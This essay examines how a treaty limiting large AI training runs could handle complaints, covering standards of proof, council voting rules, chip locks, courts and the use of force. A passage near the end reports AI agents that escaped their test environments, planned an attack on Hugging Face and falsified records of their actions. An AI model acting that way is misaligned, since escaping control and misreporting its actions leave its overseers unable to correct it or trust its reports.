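If a review body wrongly finds a breach, a company may lose the use of its chips (10,000 H100s cost about $300 million in 2025), and the accused state may have to reveal secrets needlessly. Under the MIRI drafts, another government might bomb the site. Governments would be less likely to believe the next finding. If the body misses a real breach, the project continues, and rivals that later hear of it may start their own. If the project produced a superintelligence that nobody could control, no later ruling could undo the harm.

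A simple calculation shows how these costs affect the standard of proof. Let p be the probability that the accused state is guilty, C the harm from acting against an innocent state, and L the harm from failing to act against a guilty one. Acting does less expected harm than waiting if:

p > C ÷ (C + L)

If acting against an innocent party would do as much harm as missing a breach, the review body should act when guilt is more likely than not. If missing a breach would do 99 times as much harm, a probability of guilt just over 1 per cent is enough.

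On its own, this would justify almost any measure against a danger to all of humanity, and supporters of the 2003 invasion of Iraq used similar reasoning. But C depends on what the body does. An inspection disrupts a business for a few days, but an attack on a nuclear-armed state could start a war almost as terrible as the disaster it was meant to prevent. L should also include only the harm that acting would prevent, which may be very little if copies of the model exist elsewhere.

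It therefore makes more sense to have several standards of proof than one. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of responses to ambiguous evidence, starting with a request for clarification and a focused investigation, followed by more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of the suspected chips, and partial penalties. A reasonable suspicion should be enough for an inspection. A short shutdown needs somewhat stronger evidence, but it is reversible and halts the run while inspectors work, which is especially useful when a run takes three days. Lasting penalties should require clear proof, and the use of force should require something close to the "fully conclusive" evidence that the International Court of Justice requires for genocide.

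The nuclear agency's board can report a state when inspectors cannot account for its nuclear material. This test is a good model for missing chips, and an AI treaty could likewise treat a failure to account for a large number of them as a breach. The later MIRI draft also forbids parties to hide things deliberately from each other's satellites, so a review body would not need to establish what was in a site before finding that a state had concealed it.

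A low standard for starting investigations would produce many false alarms. Suppose monitors check 500 sites in one country every month and wrongly flag 1 per cent of them. That makes 60 false alarms a year, three times the number of challenge inspections the MIRI drafts allow in any one country. Staff would have to settle most of them by asking for an explanation, so the clarification step is still useful even though it is too slow to stop a large run.

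### What a complaint could add

Complaints would help most in detecting undeclared data centres and missing chips. Routine monitoring starts from what each state declares, so it can miss what a state leaves out. Other governments may have satellite pictures, customs records or informants that reveal these omissions, as the United States did with North Korea. They should pass on what they know while a site is still under construction or chips are still in transit, without waiting for proof that anyone has trained a forbidden model.

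At declared sites, a complaint would rarely be the first sign of an oversized run, because resident inspectors would see far more than a foreign government could. A complaint could still help if another party thought the inspectors were overlooking something, or if the host kept them out or switched off their cameras. Such interference is much easier to prove than a forbidden run.

A government's complaint about a small research team would usually have to start with a report from an insider. An engineer could report directly to the treaty's staff, so the government might add little except asylum and political support. But the government could complain if the other state punished the engineer or refused to investigate, and there might be public evidence of either.

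Much of this information could reach inspectors as a private tip, without the diplomatic friction of an accusation. But the staff might ignore a tip, or a director might put it aside to avoid offending a powerful member. A formal complaint is harder to ignore, because it goes to the Council and the accused state has to answer it.

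## Who could judge a complaint against the United States or China, and what would follow?

A formal complaint is easy to ignore if the body that receives it cannot act. The United States holds roughly 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15 per cent, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). A treaty limiting large training runs would therefore mostly affect these two countries, and most serious suspicions of a violation would concern one or the other.

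No such treaty could work without the United States and China, either. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Either government can therefore insist, as a condition of joining, that nobody judge it without its consent. The later of MIRI's two draft treaties gives both governments this protection.

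### How the consensus rule works

Suppose Brazil complains about a secret American data centre. The United States has five days to explain, and replies that the building is a military site without AI chips. Brazil then asks for an inspection. The Executive Council, which consists of the United States and China, can order one only if both agree. China votes in favour, but the United States votes against, so the request fails.

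The United States could also block any penalty or any finding that it had broken the treaty. Brazil could not appeal to a court or to an assembly of the parties, and the draft gives the review conference no power to overrule the Council. If Brazil had accused Indonesia instead, the United States and China might well have agreed, in which case Indonesia would have had to open the site within 24 hours. The procedure can therefore compel any party except the United States and China, which hold 90 per cent of the computing power.

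China would be in a stronger position than Brazil. It could withhold its inspectors' approval from the larger permitted training runs at declared American sites. It also has its own intelligence services and could threaten to restart its AI development. But it would still need American consent to inspect an undeclared site.

Scher and colleagues argue that the small council is realistic and can act quickly. They add that requiring consensus protects the treaty from short-term pressure to relax its limits. MIRI kept the consensus rule in its May 2026 summary.

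Protecting the limits is a good reason to require consensus for changing them, but not for checking whether a party has broken them. The drafters could keep consensus for changes and adopt a lower voting threshold for inspections. They expect that the Council may grow, and under the present rule each new member, such as Japan or India, would have a veto, which would make complaints harder to pursue.

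### Changing the vote

The table shows what would happen to Brazil's request under different voting rules, assuming Brazil has no seat on the council. The 15-member council comes from Article III of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft.

| Rule for ordering the inspection | Council of two | Council of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| All members must approve | The United States can block it | Any member can block it |
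| A majority must approve | The United States can block it | It needs 8 votes |
| A majority must approve, and the accused has no vote | China decides alone | It needs 8 of the other 14 votes |
| It goes ahead unless three quarters vote to stop it | It goes ahead unless China also votes to stop it | It goes ahead unless 12 vote to stop it |

The case for excluding the accused is that nobody should judge their own conduct. Article 27 of the United Nations Charter applies this principle in part. It requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council votes on a peaceful settlement, although Council members have seldom followed the rule. On a council of two, however, exclusion would let China alone decide whether to inspect American sites, and the United States alone decide whether to inspect Chinese ones. Each would reasonably fear that the other was looking for secrets. Exclusion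 makes more sense on a larger council, where it removes only one vote of many. But friendly governments could still help the accused by staying away, because the 15-member council needs two thirds of its members present.

Letting inspections go ahead unless the council stops them would help Brazil more, because China could simply not vote instead of openly taking Brazil's side. The World Trade Organization made its rulings almost automatic in a similar way. The main objection is that either power could inspect the other at will, but the draft's limit of 20 inspections a year in each country would restrain this.

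In their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a yearly quota of short-notice inspections at listed sites. The United States had earlier asked for inspections anywhere, but backed away when it began to look as if the Soviet Union might agree, partly because US intelligence agencies and weapons makers did not want Soviet visitors. A quota of inspections at declared data centres therefore has a precedent. It would be much harder to get the United States and China to accept surprise visits to undeclared ones, where complaints would be most useful.

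### An independent secretariat

The treaty could let its agency's staff order inspections, so that no government would have to accuse the United States or China. The staff would also see every country's declarations and could compare them with tips from governments and whistleblowers. Under Article X of the book's draft, the agency carries out challenge inspections, but the council has to approve them.

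Under the later draft, the Director-General, who heads the technical staff, may change the limits on training at once if delay would be dangerous. The change lasts 30 days without the Council's approval. The drafters could let the Director-General order an inspection on the same terms, unless both Council members objected. The inspection would be over well before the 30 days ended.

Keeping the Director-General independent would be difficult. In the later draft, the Council appoints the Director-General for four years, renewable once, and only Council members pay for the organisation. A director who hoped for a second term would hesitate to send inspectors to an American military base. A single, longer term would help, and so would contributions from all parties, which the book's draft provides for.

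### Penalties that need no vote

The "snapback" clause on Iran brought sanctions back unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. An AI treaty could go further by building the penalty into the chips. Scher and colleagues mention two ways to do this, though their draft adopts neither. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's large chip clusters. Or new chips could contain locks that disable them unless several countries regularly give approval.

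The proposed devices are meant to deter states from leaving the treaty, but they could also punish a breach. Nobody could seize a million chips in Texas against the American government's will, but other countries could keep them locked by withholding approval. If Brazil or Japan were one of the countries whose approval was required, it would have real influence over a great power.

The technology is not ready, however. Scher and colleagues think chip owners could probably get around today's remote controls. The switches would also be an obvious target for hackers in a war. Shutting down chips that hospitals and banks rely on could do great harm if the accusation proved false. A temporary lock would be safer than a permanent switch, but either government might still regard it as a weapon its rival could use.

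Other countries already have some power over the supply of chips. Trager points out in a December 2026 essay for *Foreign Affairs* that the Netherlands could withhold its most advanced chip-making machines, Germany could withhold optical equipment, and South Korea could withhold memory. Japan and Taiwan could withhold materials. Neither Washington nor Beijing could veto such a decision. But most of these suppliers depend on the United States for their defence, so they would be more likely to use this power against China than against the United States.

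### Judges

Scher and colleagues note that the chemical weapons treaty encourages parties to refer disputes to the International Court of Justice, but their draft does not. A court would have clear advantages for Brazil, because no great power could veto a judgment and other governments could cite the judgment when they imposed sanctions.

Both powers have rejected such judgments. In 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States over its support for armed rebels and the mining of Nicaraguan harbours. When the Court decided it could hear the case, the United States stopped taking part and withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction. It lost in 1986 and then vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. China refused to take part in a case the Philippines brought under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, and rejected the tribunal's award in 2016.

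A court would also be far too slow to stop a training run. It might be more useful for questions that can wait, such as what an unclear article means or whether an attack on a data centre was lawful.

### Force as a last resort

The MIRI drafts contain a clause on "Protective Actions", which include military strikes. Scher and colleagues think the threat of such actions exists even without the clause. They think no treaty can stop a government from doing what it considers necessary for its own security, and that world leaders who understood the danger would probably be willing to use limited force. They also think the threat must be credible to a government that wrongly expects superintelligence to benefit it.

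The precedents for responding with sabotage or force are mixed. Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly made together, had destroyed many Iranian centrifuges by 2010 without a bombing campaign. In 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for obstructing weapons inspectors. The inspectors left just before the bombing and did not return for nearly four years.

The clause relies on Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments and lawyers accept that a state may also strike first when an attack is about to happen. The drafts instead require evidence that a state is developing superintelligence or is about to start, even if it is not about to attack anyone. Because they presume that any unauthorised run above the limit aims at superintelligence, proof that a run was too large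 might be enough to justify an air strike.

Supporters could answer that the last chance to prevent the harm may come long before anything that looks like an attack. Some lawyers argue that a state may act in its last window of opportunity, but they have in mind an enemy who intends to attack, and a company that loses control of its AI by accident has no such intention. The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility allow a state to plead necessity when it faces grave danger, but not to excuse breaking the most basic rules of international law, which include the ban on aggression. The Security Council could lawfully authorise force, but the United States and China could each veto that too.

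A government that truly expected human extinction would probably not let the Charter stop it from using force. That supports Scher and colleagues' claim that the threat of force exists anyway, but it weakens their case for authorising force in the treaty. The authorisation would matter most when the evidence was doubtful and a government wanted legal cover. The drafts' limits on force, such as the ban on seizing territory, are more valuable than the authorisation, and the drafters could keep them without it.

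Even those limits would be hard to apply to a great power. The Executive Council's review of each action would not help much, because in the later draft the United States or China could veto a finding against itself. It is also hard to believe that the United States would keep the promise not to retaliate after a Chinese strike on Texas (the promise is also in *Article XII* of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft). Both countries have nuclear weapons, so a government would be much more likely to use the clause against a weaker state.

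The clause could also damage the complaint procedure. The Council may recommend Protective Actions once it finds a violation, so an accused government could see a complaint as the start of a case for war. It might hide its chips instead of explaining them, especially since the treaty's register of large clusters would also serve as a list of targets. A government that wanted an explanation but not a war might not complain.

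Requiring every party to complain before it attacks would slow down a hasty government, but it would also make complaints look even more like preparation for an attack. A separate first stage, in which a party could ask for clarification or an inspection without alleging a breach, could partly address this. Nothing the party learned at that stage could by itself justify force.

### The sceptics

All these remedies depend on the great powers accepting a binding treaty. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, compared ways of governing military technology and found no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful technology that had no ready substitute. Chemical weapons fit this pattern, since the powers that gave them up had other ways to destroy an enemy, but an AI that could plan a war better than any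 general might have no substitute.

Emery-Xu and colleagues consider three other possibilities. Governments could stop AI technology from spreading to new countries and agree on norms for its use, which is the only multilateral approach to powerful military technology that has a strong precedent. They could restrict AI development and verify compliance, though some verification problems may have no technical solution. Or they could put the technology under an international monopoly, as many scholars and officials wanted for nuclear energy in the 1940s. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that it is too early to know which is most feasible.

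Supporters of a ban can reply that a weapon is useful only if its owner controls it. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues that superintelligent systems would pursue their own objectives and would not be tools. A government that believed this would have no reason to want a substitute. The MIRI drafts also leave existing models and many specialised systems in use, which armies could use instead. These are fair answers, but they depend on what governments believe, and a general who expects to control superintelligence will want it whatever else the treaty allows.

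In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht objects to building institutions in advance. The United States can regulate its own companies and wants little from other countries on AI. Verification would also expose secrets that the United States and China both guard. Governments' views of AI change faster than diplomats can negotiate. The European Union's AI Act began as a technical law on consumer products and nearly failed when AI became a major political issue halfway through.

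Leicht expects agreements to come after a shock, in late-night summits on narrow problems. The naval powers limited their battleships in 1922 only when Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more ships. Leicht therefore wants experts to have short, separate proposals "in the drawer" before a shock comes.

Scher and colleagues reply that waiting could make the problem much harder. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, inspectors must control its use as well as further training, and by then more countries will have large numbers of chips. AI Frontiers adds that the tools for a slowdown are ready and only political will is missing. But Leicht argues that political will comes from events, not from good tools.

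Leicht also doubts that middle-sized countries can achieve much, because they have little leverage and the great powers would suspect them of trying to catch up. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr disagree, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). They suggest that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil join the European Union in admitting AI companies to their markets only if the companies accept safety tests and independent audits. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* is more cautious, arguing that such countries cannot enforce a pause but can draft standards that rivals would not propose to each other.

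A complaint procedure would fit quite well in Leicht's drawer of ready proposals, because two rivals could adopt it overnight after an accident. A duty to answer another government's questions within five days can be written in a few lines, and it doesn't require inspectors or agreement on how dangerous AI is.

### Alternatives to a judge

Trager's proposed standards body, which would check countries' laws instead of inspecting their companies, would avoid many of these problems. Laws are public, so anyone can see whether the United States requires companies to report AI incidents. The body could get more information from the companies that supply computing power. It could also change its standards quickly, as the Financial Action Task Force did when it adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks. Trager thinks the United States and China would probably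 join, especially if their trading partners did.

The task force's record suggests that great powers would still get gentler treatment. In 2016 it gave the United States its lowest rating for rules on identifying the real owners of companies, a serious weakness in fighting money laundering, but did not put the country on its grey list. A similar body for AI might also hesitate to tell its members to stop trading with the largest AI supplier.

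*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes preventing breaches instead of judging them. Governments would build AI agents that follow instructions unless doing so would break a chosen treaty. If AI systems did most of the work in AI laboratories, and a government wanted to start a forbidden training run, its own agents might refuse to help. Other countries could then monitor less intrusively.

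The article acknowledges technical, legal and political obstacles. The agents would have to interpret the treaty, under the ordinary rules of international law or with the help of special tribunals, so someone would still have to settle disputes. A government could also keep an unrestricted copy of the AI for secret work. Developers cannot yet rely on their agents to obey. Trager recounts that about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from their test environments in 2026 and planned an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The agents knew OpenAI would disapprove and falsified records of their actions.

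### What Washington and Beijing have said

The United States has rejected international control of AI. On 22 September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Gulf News, *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them 'globalist scheme'*). The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance" (dpa-AFX, *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*). At a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said again that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026).

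China sounds more willing. At the same Security Council meeting, its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for a global system of governance as soon as possible, according to *Китай попытался перехватить контроль над ИИ у США* (2026), from the Russian technology site CNews. In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that China and the United States should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026). In *Why the U.S. and China can't hit the brakes on AI*, Lee (2026) sees a domestic motive for such restraint in the Chinese government's fear of AI that could hack state institutions or spread disorder.

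But Fu wanted the system to be based on consensus, which would give China a veto. None of these statements includes an offer to admit foreign inspectors or let an outside body judge China's conduct. Gulf News noted that China also did not join the September call by more than 20 countries for binding safety measures.

The two governments are more willing to talk to each other. Their planned channel for AI incidents is part of a wider "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that they agreed to in September (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would also cover ways to test advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. In Shenzhen, Trump and President Xi Jinping also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Neither government put this in a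 written statement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), so it would be hard to base a complaint on it.

If the dialogue ever dealt with accusations, it might resemble the Standing Consultative Commission, in which American and Soviet officials privately discussed compliance with their missile treaties from 1972. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the missile defence treaty did not allow one. The Soviet Union said it was for tracking objects in space. The United States kept raising the matter and refused to conclude a new treaty on long-range nuclear weapons until the Soviet Union dealt with the radar. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation, and the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle the radar.

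No third party judged the case, and the United States did not use force. It had its own satellites and something the Soviet Union wanted. The admission still came only after six years and a change of Soviet leader. Six years would be much too long to wait in a dispute over an AI training run. A country like Brazil would also not take part in such talks and would have to persuade one of the two powers to raise its complaint.
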